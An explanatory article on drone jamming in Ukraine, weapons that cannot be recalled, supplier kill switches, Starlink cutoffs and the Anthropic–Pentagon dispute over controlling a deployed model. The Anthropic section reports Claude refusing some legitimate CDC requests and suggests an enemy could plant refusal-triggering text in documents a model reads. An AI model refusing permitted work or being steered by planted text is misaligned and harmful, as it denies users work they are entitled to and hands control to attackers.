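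## Jamming in Ukraine and drones that no one can recall

Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month, according to the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, and both sides routinely try to jam each other's drones. Many are first-person-view drones, which carry explosives and are flown into a target by a pilot using video from an onboard camera. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that, by the end of 2025, Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80 per cent of enemy targets destroyed. An army whose drones can fly through jamming therefore has a large advantage, but some ways of making drones resistant to jamming leave nobody able to call off an attack.

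### How jamming defeats a piloted drone

The pilot sends steering commands to the drone over one radio link and receives video over another. A jammer can block either link, so the pilot may lose steering while still receiving video, or lose video while still being able to steer.

A jammer on a vehicle mainly threatens the steering link, because that link's receiver is on the drone, which gets closer to the jammer as it attacks. The video receiver is with the crew, often several kilometres away, so jamming it takes more power or a better position, such as a hilltop. Even without a jammer, the drone may lose both links if it drops behind trees or buildings in its final dive.

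Suppose the jammer blocks the steering link within 300 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres a second. The pilot loses control 12 seconds before impact. A truck driving at 10 metres a second moves 120 metres in that time, so a drone that holds its last course will miss it. The drone may still hit a parked truck, and the pilot can no longer turn it away if a farmer walks up to the truck in those 12 seconds.

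### Guidance for the last stretch

Designers can get a drone through those last seconds by giving it a small computer that tracks the target in the camera picture. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen while the link still works. The computer can then steer the drone without a radio link. It stores the marked patch of the picture and searches each new frame for the closest match. If the patch drifts left, the computer turns the drone left. It repeats this search and correction many times a second until impact.

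Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told New Scientist that his unit's drones can lock on to targets and steer themselves over the last metres. He added that they do not choose targets without an operator, as reported in 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. The operator is in the loop only until the drone locks on, and if jamming then cuts the link, nobody can break off the attack.

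The distance at which the pilot locks on determines how long the drone is beyond recall. At 25 metres a second, a drone locked on at 300 metres can't be stopped for the last 12 seconds of its flight, and one locked on at two kilometres can't be stopped for the last 80. Locking on from farther away lets the drone cross a wider belt of jamming, but it also gives somebody more time to walk into view. If the target passes behind a tree or another vehicle drives in front of it, the computer may start following the wrong object, and a pilot who has lost the link can't correct the mistake.

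The best-known estimate of what this guidance achieves comes from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), she put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control and around 70 to 80 per cent for drones that steer themselves to the target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, gave a somewhat better figure for ordinary drones in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025). They wrote that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent reached them.

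Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial in which crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets and jammers. Crews may have used the guided drones on easier missions or given them to better pilots. Both estimates are also from early 2025 and may be out of date. A drone that reaches a tank doesn't always destroy it, and the figures don't measure how often a guided drone hit the wrong thing, or something the pilot would have spared if the link had held.

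Even so, the difference is large enough to explain why armies want the guidance. A crew needs an average of about 6.7 drones per hit at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent, so a guided drone could cost five times as much without raising the cost per hit. The Cipher Brief puts the cheapest attack drones at $400, so a guided one would be worth buying at up to $2,000. If ordinary drones succeed 30 per cent of the time, the middle of the RUSI range, that limit falls to $1,000.

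### Stronger radio links

Other engineers try to keep the link working. A crew can hop between frequencies, use directional antennas, or send up a second drone to relay the signal. If the relay is 5 kilometres from the attacking drone and the crew is 15 kilometres from it, the relay's signal reaches the drone (15 ÷ 5)² = 9 times as strong as one the crew sends with equal power. The relay can also transmit over hills that would block a signal from the ground. Ukrainian forces also attack the jammers with munitions that home in on the jamming signals.

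A pilot with a stronger link can still abort, but only while the link holds. Swope, in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, describes a race in which a method that works one week may be obsolete the next. Satellite services such as Starlink have offered some protection, though he writes that Russia has become better at degrading them. Commanders therefore can't be sure before a mission that someone will be able to stop the drone at every point in it.

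### How far a cable solves the problem

A fibre-optic cable avoids this uncertainty. The drone unrolls a spool of glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre settles on the ground behind it. Commands and video travel through the glass as light, which a radio jammer can't affect. The pilot usually has a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away in the last second. An enemy would need physical access to the fibre to forge an order.

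Fibre-optic drones survive jamming, and people can still stop them. This is strong evidence that an army does not have to choose between the two. According to Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, the two armies fly so many of these drones that their fibres litter the treetops in contested areas.

The fibre's weight limits how far the drone can fly. Ordinary telecoms fibre is a glass thread 0.125 millimetres thick in a plastic coating that doubles its diameter. Given the densities of the two materials, a kilometre contains about 27 grams of glass and 40 of plastic, so 10 kilometres weigh about 0.7 kilograms and 20 kilometres about 1.3, not counting the spool. A drone that can lift 3 kilograms would have about 2.3 kilograms left for its warhead and the spool's casing with 10 kilometres of fibre, 1.7 with 20 and 0.3 with 40.

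Larger drones can carry more fibre, but only up to a limit. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance can now strike command posts and depots up to 150 kilometres behind the front, according to a Bloomberg report that the Ukrainian news site Glavcom cites. A fibre of that length would weigh about 10 kilograms and would have to stay intact across trees, roads and power lines.

The fibre can snag or snap on short flights too, and soldiers who find it can cut it, so the drone needs a lost-link rule like any other drone. If it is set to carry on when the fibre breaks, the operator can no longer stop it, as with jamming. If it is set to fall to the ground, the operator can stop it for as long as it is able to attack.

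A fibre-optic cable doesn't protect the pilot either. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. A fibre drone gives off no radio signal for the Russians to locate, but they can follow the fibre back towards the crew. Each drone also needs a pilot, and Ukraine's front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength.

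Jamming alone is therefore a weak reason to give up the ability to stop a drone within about 20 kilometres of its crew. The shortage of pilots and the danger to them are better reasons, and a cable doesn't remove either. A cable also isn't a practical substitute for autonomy in strikes much further away, or when one person supervises a large group of drones.

### Flying without a link

A drone can fly without a link and still leave the attack to a person. Corbett proposes that crews load a drone with a short list of tasks, modelled on the "commander's intent" that tells soldiers what to achieve if they lose contact with headquarters. In his example, a reconnaissance drone cut off by jamming flies to a series of areas the unit chose beforehand, looks for vehicles on a target list and works out their positions. It then flies back to where it lost the link and on towards its operator until it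 can report what it found.

This method keeps human consent but delays it. If the drone finds a tank 5 kilometres inside the jammed area and flies at 20 metres a second, it needs more than four minutes to get back into contact. The tank may have left by then, but a parked command post probably hasn't, so the method works much better against targets that stay in place. Corbett adds that no single military drone had all the necessary technology when he wrote.

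An autonomous drone can also stray far from its intended target. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. According to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, one possible explanation is that Russian jamming confused the drone's autonomous systems. If so, a crew with a working link might have noticed that the drone was off course and aborted.

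### The test near Bakhmut

At a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that his drones had already chosen and killed soldiers while nobody was in contact with the drones. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* gives the fullest account of his claim outside New Scientist.

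Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes to an area near the eastern Ukrainian towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to what the company called "Terminator mode", searching the area and attacking whatever their software recognised as a target. The crew had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later flew over to check the results, which Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

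Reports disagree about the date. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the New Scientist article to 10 June 2026 and places the test two years earlier. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* give 2024. But Glavcom also places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the large one around Bakhmut took place in 2023. By mid-2024 the Ukrainians were defending Chasiv Yar against Russian attacks.

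The year 2024 is much better supported than 2023. 24 Kanal writes of "one of" Ukraine's counteroffensives, which could mean a local counterattack, and no outlet dates the test to 2023. The month is less certain, though Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around the middle of 2024. All these dates come from Kokhanovskyy's own account.

Nearly everything known about the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and nobody has published footage of it. The piloted drones could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not necessarily what had hit them, because artillery and other drones were also killing people in the area. What happened to the rest of the ten drones is also unclear. Kokhanovskyy says the government is discussing with manufacturers whether to relax its ban on full autonomy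 in the final stage of an attack, and a successful test would help his side. But the technology he describes is plausible, and he also says the ban has prevented wider use, which he would have little reason to volunteer if he only wanted to impress buyers.

If his account is accurate, the only limits on the attack were the drones' batteries and the settings the crew chose before launch, such as the search area. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said. A Russian who tried to surrender would have depended on the software to recognise the surrender. The crew also had to be sure that no Ukrainian soldier would enter the area, which is hard to guarantee during a counterattack.

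### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this and other Molniya drones.

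Ukrainian investigators found video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its data was not encrypted, so they could see terrain images for navigation and, they said, code that showed what kinds of targets the drone was trained to recognise. They believe that a Russian operator programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station, where the software was to pick out a particular object, probably the propane tanks.

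The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that civilians were sheltering nearby. On this account, the drone crashed on its way to the tanks, and the software did not target the three people. A piloted drone might also have crashed, but a pilot who saw people by the building could have tried to turn away.

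The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either, so the missing antenna doesn't show that the drone chose its own target. That claim depends on the drone's code, which Ukrainian officials have described but outsiders have not been able to check. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, each with an Nvidia computer inside, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

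Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports that Nvidia confirmed the part was a Jetson Orin and said it does not sell these general-purpose computers directly to Russia. The confirmation does not establish what software the computer was running. Newsbeast also cites Bondar's caution that Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. In Zaporizhzhia, a person apparently chose the petrol station, so the Russians gave the machine less freedom than Kokhanovskyy says he gave his.

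Defenders also lose their cheapest ways to stop a drone if it has no radio receiver for commands. They have no command link to jam and can't forge an abort order, and equipment that detects drones by their transmissions gives no warning. They would have to shoot the drone down, catch it in a net or deceive its camera. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the air defences in Zaporizhzhia, called such weapons a danger to the whole world.

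Ukraine is testing similar weapons. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were trying out AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, though nobody has reported any deaths from them. Fedorov's account is hard to reconcile with Major Polozhukhno's assurance, unless the major was speaking only for his own unit. It also seems to conflict with the ministry's ban, unless the ban exempts tests.

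### Relax the requirement, or admit that it has worn thin?

Swope, who works at CSIS, wants the United States to build more weapons that can attack without an operator. He argues that soldiers can keep fighting after they lose contact with their commanders, but remotely operated machines cannot. He also thinks autonomy changes the incentive to jam. If Russia and China have drones that don't need radio, they can jam as much of the spectrum as they like, while an enemy that still depends on radio loses its whole drone force.

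That second argument is a good one against relying entirely on radio, although it applies equally to cables and to drones that fly back to report. Swope proposes building weapons with two modes, so that commanders use full autonomy only when conditions call for it. His example is Bullfrog, an American gun that shoots down drones. But as with Spider's override, crews would have to choose full autonomy before they lost the link, or else the weapon would have to switch to it automatically when jammed.

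Fedorov's more immediate reason for wanting autonomy was to get drone operators off the battlefield. The Cipher Brief quotes him as saying that Ukraine needs to do this, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. Working remotely saves operators' lives and still lets them stop the drones, but it makes the drones more dependent on long-distance communications that Russia can attack.

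The Cipher Brief article accepts that people can't approve everything, but criticizes armies for keeping a human in the loop in name when the conditions for real control are gone. One example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that finds targets in video from drones and cameras. It can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people must confirm before anyone fires. The article warns that tired analysts may approve whatever the software recommends.

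The number alone does not prove this. If each check took two minutes, 12,000 checks a week would take 400 hours. Ten analysts could do that in a 40-hour week, and Ukraine could surely find ten. The more serious difficulties are that targets arrive in bursts during an attack, many will move within minutes, and the analysts may have only the same blurred picture as the software. More analysts would help with the bursts but would not make the picture clearer.

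The article does favour letting the machine fire when defending against a mass drone attack. It says Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts Russian ones, is designed to work without a person approving each interception, and argues that waiting for approval could lead to more deaths. Reports differ on whether Ukraine's rules allow this, and 24 Kanal writes that a person must still confirm the final attack even when the target is a drone.

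Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, goes further and calls human control in jammed missions "an illusion". He argues that nobody can check what the drone detected, even after the strike. His argument holds for the test near Bakhmut, where the crew had no video, but it is too sweeping for a drone that follows a target its pilot marked 12 seconds earlier, because a person looked at that target and chose it.

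In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, Ayeza Areej asks for limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to deactivate them. A crew can set such limits before launch, but it can't monitor a drone or order it to deactivate without a link.

There is also a military case for keeping people involved. Glavcom cites Anthony King of the University of Exeter, who thinks that human control is more effective than full autonomy at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. If he is right, an army that removes human control loses some fighting power as well as the ability to stop the weapon. The hit-rate estimates don't contradict him, because they cover drones whose targets a person had chosen.

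### The British debate

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The defence minister James Cartlidge told Parliament in 2023 that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, according to News' *UK minister* (2023).

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional because drone warfare had advanced so quickly. The blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes the armed forces minister, Al Carns, as telling the newspaper, "I always say there must be a human in the loop." He added that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, since Britain's adversaries would not accept the same restriction. According to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την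 τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), he insisted that this did not contradict government policy and that strict rules would remain. He also pointed out that some British missiles can already find and attack targets with limited human involvement.

Carns's argument about adversaries is weaker than the one about jamming. Russia fields drones that their operators can't stop, but this doesn't show that Britain would fight better with such drones. Jamming does give Britain a reason to use them, because it can make a drone that needs human approval useless.

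Critics object mainly on legal grounds. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, quoted by TecnoAndroid, warned that the change could put heavy pressure on the rules for accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had similar doubts in 2014, when he chaired a commission that questioned whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants. Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?* reports that he has changed his mind, because war has sped up and he believes that AI can now apply moral rules written by people. He expects humans to supervise the weapons ("on the loop") instead of approving each attack ("in the loop"). Jamming would cut off that supervision too, so the drone's actions would depend on the rules in its software.

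techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026) describes a Ministry of Defence review, begun in February 2026, of the "safety-related and operational regulations" for developing, testing and deploying uncrewed and autonomous systems. Some accounts of the debate treat the review as a move towards dropping the human requirement. It might lead to looser targeting rules, but targeting is not its stated subject. In June the government promised more than £5 billion for drones over four years, but the announcement set no rule on human approval.

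Britain has changed prime minister since then, but the new government has kept the 2022 wording. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that autonomous weapons can help the armed forces operate where an enemy contests or denies access, and that their use must include context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. That wording leaves open whether choosing an area and a type of target before launch would be enough human involvement once jamming has cut the link.

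## Switches held by a supplier or an ally

In the cases so far, only a weapon's own side and the enemy had any chance of stopping it. When a country imports aircraft or rents satellite links, the supplier may be able to stop those too. Authentication doesn't protect against this, because the supplier has valid keys or wrote the software that checks them. Its stop order is genuine even if the commander in the field sees it as an attack. If the weapon needs regular updates or parts, the supplier can also stop it by withholding them. An enemy who can't reach the weapon can try to hack, bribe or frighten the supplier.

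### Zittrain's case for a switch in exported arms

In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. It then used this equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, responded that autumn in Scientific American with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, in which he asked governments to consider adding a way to disable such weapons remotely.

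Zittrain's simplest mechanism is an expiry date. A tank or missile with onboard electronics would stop working on that date unless a satellite sent a coded signal to renew its permission. The signal would go out routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon. Zittrain cites the locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent. As with those locks, blocking the signal could leave the weapon unusable.

How long each permission lasts therefore matters. ISIS took Mosul on 10 June and the dam on 7 August, 58 days later. Weapons with 30-day permissions would have stopped working before the dam fell, provided ISIS could not remove the lock. Weapons with 90-day permissions might still have worked. A one-day permission would disarm thieves almost at once, but an enemy could then disable the owner's tanks by jamming the satellite signal for a day.

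Zittrain also mentions an analyst's proposal to supply Syrian rebels with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles that would work only in the Syrian theatre. Spoofing could disable such a missile in Syria or unlock it elsewhere.

He worries that a switch might fail when needed, and worries more that an enemy might hack it. He notes that tank crews start their vehicles without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle, and armies accept the risk of theft. He also warns that governments might export more arms if they thought they could disable them later, which would leave everyone worse off if captors could easily bypass the switch. For vehicles, the risk of a bypass seems the most serious weakness. ISIS had the tanks for weeks, and a mechanic with that much time may be able to replace the part that contains the lock. A missile whose lock and guidance share a chip would be harder to unlock.

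Zittrain considers three possible holders of the switch. If the Iraqi government had held it, Iraq would not have depended on anyone new. If the United States held it, weapons would become a service instead of a product, and he expects many buyers would go elsewhere. The UN Security Council could also hold it, though he concedes that disagreeing members would usually veto its use. The veto would make a wrongful stop unlikely, but would also let a permanent member protect an ally that had seized the weapons.

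### The F-35 and the denied kill switch

In 2025 European politicians began to ask whether the United States had such a switch for the F-35, an American fighter that many of their countries had bought. The F-35 carries a pilot but depends on software as heavily as many drones do. In March the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine for about a week, which showed how quickly American support could end. A spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He could imagine Washington demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if it refused.

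The Pentagon's F-35 office replied, "There is no kill switch." Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has published evidence of a hidden switch. Foreign buyers can't fully check the denial, because the United States has not given them the complete source code. But a switch would also endanger the United States, which flies more F-35s than anyone else and would have to keep China and Russia from finding it.

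The United States could weaken an ally's F-35 fleet without a switch. The F-35 identifies enemy radars by comparing their signals with a library called a mission data file, and most buyers rely on laboratories in the United States to update it. Without updates, the aircraft can still fly and fire its weapons, but its warnings to the pilot become less reliable as the enemy introduces new radars. Spare parts come from a shared pool that the United States manages, and a shortage eventually grounds aircraft. Israel is a partial exception because it negotiated the right to install some of its own systems and do more of its own maintenance.

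If a country with 40 F-35s stopped receiving parts and each month lost 5 per cent of the aircraft that could still fly, it would have about 29 flyable aircraft after six months and 22 after a year. Iran's experience suggests that a determined owner can keep aircraft flying much longer. The United States cut off parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, and Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others and smuggling in components. The F-14 relied far less on software, though, so an F-35 fleet might not last as long.

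A kill switch could work in the middle of a battle, whereas withholding spare parts takes months to have an effect, and the buyer can see it happening. Governments can prepare for a parts cutoff by stockpiling parts or buying some aircraft from other suppliers.

The channel that delivers software updates is also a target for enemies. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues that any weapon connected to a network already contains the means of its remote defeat. This is too broad, because a radio that only carries messages may not have access to the flight controls, but the argument is much stronger for an update channel, which exists to change the weapon's software. The article also cites 12,077 cyber-attacks that the Pentagon reported between 2015 and 2021, but that count covers the whole department and doesn't show how often anyone got into a weapon.

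### Starlink in Ukraine

A communications provider can act much faster than a supplier of parts. SpaceX's Starlink satellites provide internet access through small terminals, which Ukrainian units use to send drone video to their headquarters and to control some long-range drones. SpaceX can turn off the service in a particular area or for individual terminals.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive of late September 2022. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters it affected areas including parts of the Kherson region. At least 100 terminals reportedly lost service. Surveillance drones lost their connections, artillery crews who used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later retook the town. SpaceX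 called the reporting inaccurate.

Musk has confirmed that he separately refused a Ukrainian request that September to activate coverage near Crimea so that explosive sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused because he thought it would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched the service off, then corrected himself and said it had never been on there. In both accounts, the boats lost contact. Isaacson also wrote that the Russian ambassador in Washington had told Musk that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. If so, Russia may have helped protect its fleet by warning the supplier, without using a jammer or a stolen code.

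On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, this time without an order. The company blamed the software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and that units had carried out missions without video feeds. Pilots who flew short-range drones over direct radio links could presumably keep flying, but their commanders could not see the video.

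An outage of two and a half hours is about 0.03 per cent of a year, and a household would barely notice it. For an army, the danger is that every unit loses service at once. Russia could have gained a great deal from knowing in advance when the outage would happen.

A supplier's switch can also hurt the enemy. Russian troops had acquired Starlink terminals, and in February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began to block all terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list. Ukrainian units also had to register their terminals or lose service. The block resembles what Zittrain had proposed for tanks, and it worked partly because a stolen terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites.

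### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

In 2026 the Pentagon said that one of its American suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, could interfere with military operations. Anthropic had provided it with versions of its language model, Claude, on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations and designated it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of defence work.

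Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Judge Rita Lin quotes the memo in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a later declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. Consent could then come late, with soldiers waiting for a company executive instead of an officer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

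Anthropic answered that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its terms by technical means. To change Claude, it would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. In a public statement in February, the company had promised to help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon chose another supplier. Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

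The government did not rebut this evidence, and by August it had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor. Lin then struck down the designation, which rested on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She ruled, among other things, that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

Hegseth had made a second designation under another law, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could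 manipulate a deployed model. The majority found it sufficient that the company trains Claude and could in theory supply updates. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Neither decision depends on a switch that Anthropic could use during an operation. The remaining dispute is about what a supplier builds into a model beforehand. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control, a US health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Nobody ordered the refusals, which happened because the requests resembled ones the model was supposed to turn down. An enemy who knew what Claude refuses might cause an induced stop by planting text that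 triggers a refusal in documents Claude reads for an army.

The majority's concern about training is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of a language model. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. Testing before deployment should catch many unwanted refusals, though probably not the rarest ones. The evidence in California concerned only Anthropic's access, so a cloud company that runs the servers may still be able to turn them off. If Anthropic withheld its next model, the Pentagon's existing copy would keep working but gradually fall behind, like an F-35 without new mission data.

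### Why a cloud-only model is easy to cut off

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth acted against Anthropic. The company also prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, OpenAI intends to enforce this by running its models only in data centres ("cloud-only") and not supplying copies for "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. The reasoning is that a weapon making its own decisions in battle needs its model on board, because an enemy could easily cut its connection to a data centre.

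The condition therefore limits what the Pentagon can do with the model only because the link is unreliable. It is most restrictive when the enemy has good jammers. If the enemy has no jammers, a drone could stay connected throughout its flight and take instructions from the data centre, though delay would restrict it somewhat. If the model takes two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 50 metres while it waits. That is too far for steering in the last moments but hardly matters when choosing a parked truck as the target.

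Critics quoted by Transformer say there is no firm boundary between running a model in the cloud and running it on a device. Some drones in Ukraine already use a small onboard model to recognise targets and leave everything else to the cloud. A model in a data centre could rank the targets and assign the drones without running on one. OpenAI also plans to use classifiers, programs that check how people use its models, but a source told The Verge that these could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a strike.

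Splitting the work this way also makes the lost-link rule more important. Suppose the large model checks whether the people near a target are civilians, while the small one only follows vehicles. If a jammer cuts the link, a fail-continue drone will attack without the check. Fail-stop drones would not, but a failure at the data centre could halt them all at once.

After the Starlink outage of July 2025, Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a Ukrainian system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that relying on cloud services to command units was a huge risk. He wanted local systems that work without the internet. An army could reduce the risk by running the large model on its own servers near the front, but OpenAI would then lose much of the control it expects from keeping the model in the cloud.

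## Rules that require a stop: US Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

OpenAI's condition covers only its own models. Governments make the rules for weapons in general, and one of the most detailed public examples is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires a weapon to stay within limits that its commander sets, but it doesn't require that a person be able to stop every weapon at every moment. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing an international rule for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

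### How much human judgment?

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or mention a human in the loop. A commander could apparently comply by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, which is the kind of control Wood defends.

The vagueness also makes it hard to show that an officer used too little judgment. Public statements have added to the confusion. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,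 Noah Tan (2026) says people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without starting again.

The directive doesn't apply to mines, so it covers neither Spider nor Gator. It also exempts munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles and probably fibre-optic drones flown by a pilot.

### What a weapon may do when the link fails

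Directive 3000.09 distinguishes weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a human monitors and can stop.

Under the 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, it could not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause, but its definitions lead to much the same result. A weapon that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and such weapons usually need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

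The table shows what the 2023 text allows when an enemy jams the link.

| Weapon | What it may do | Lost-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, still able to keep within its limits | Go on searching and attacking | Fail-continue allowed |
| Any weapon that can't keep within its limits | End the engagement | Fail-stop required |
| Semi-autonomous, target already selected | Attack that target | Fail-continue allowed |
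| Semi-autonomous, no target selected | Not attack | Fail-stop in effect |
| Operator-supervised | Fire only while the operator can still intervene (on a literal reading) | Fail-stop unless another link works |

The second row comes from a clause that requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Jamming blocks that input, so the weapon has to stop.

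But the weapon stops because it can't keep to its limits, not because it has lost its link. A munition that can determine its position and has 40 minutes left may therefore keep searching for targets after its radio fails. An enemy who wants to stop it has to disrupt its ability to determine its position.

Suppose the munition's permitted area is a square ten kilometres on each side, and the enemy jams its satellite navigation as well as its radio. It now estimates its position from inertial sensors, and the possible error grows by 100 metres a minute. If it stays in the middle of the square, five kilometres from the nearest edge, it is certain to be inside for 50 minutes. If it is searching one kilometre from an edge, that falls to ten minutes. Jamming therefore turns the area limit into a time limit, and vehicles near the edge benefit first. A camera that recognises the terrain would let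 the munition correct its position estimate and carry on.

A commander can also include contact with the operator among the constraints, which would make the munition fail-stop. The directive allows this but does not require it.

### Jamming before and after the target is chosen

The effect of jamming a semi-autonomous weapon depends on whether it happens before or after the operator selects a target. The directive expressly allows guidance that steers a weapon to a selected target. A drone whose pilot has marked a truck may therefore continue toward it after jamming cuts the link, so jamming at this point can prevent the pilot from stopping the attack.

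Jamming from further away has the opposite effect. If the pilot can only recognise a truck in the video from 400 metres but a jammer cuts the link at 600, the pilot can't select it. The drone then can't attack the truck unless it has an autonomous mode.

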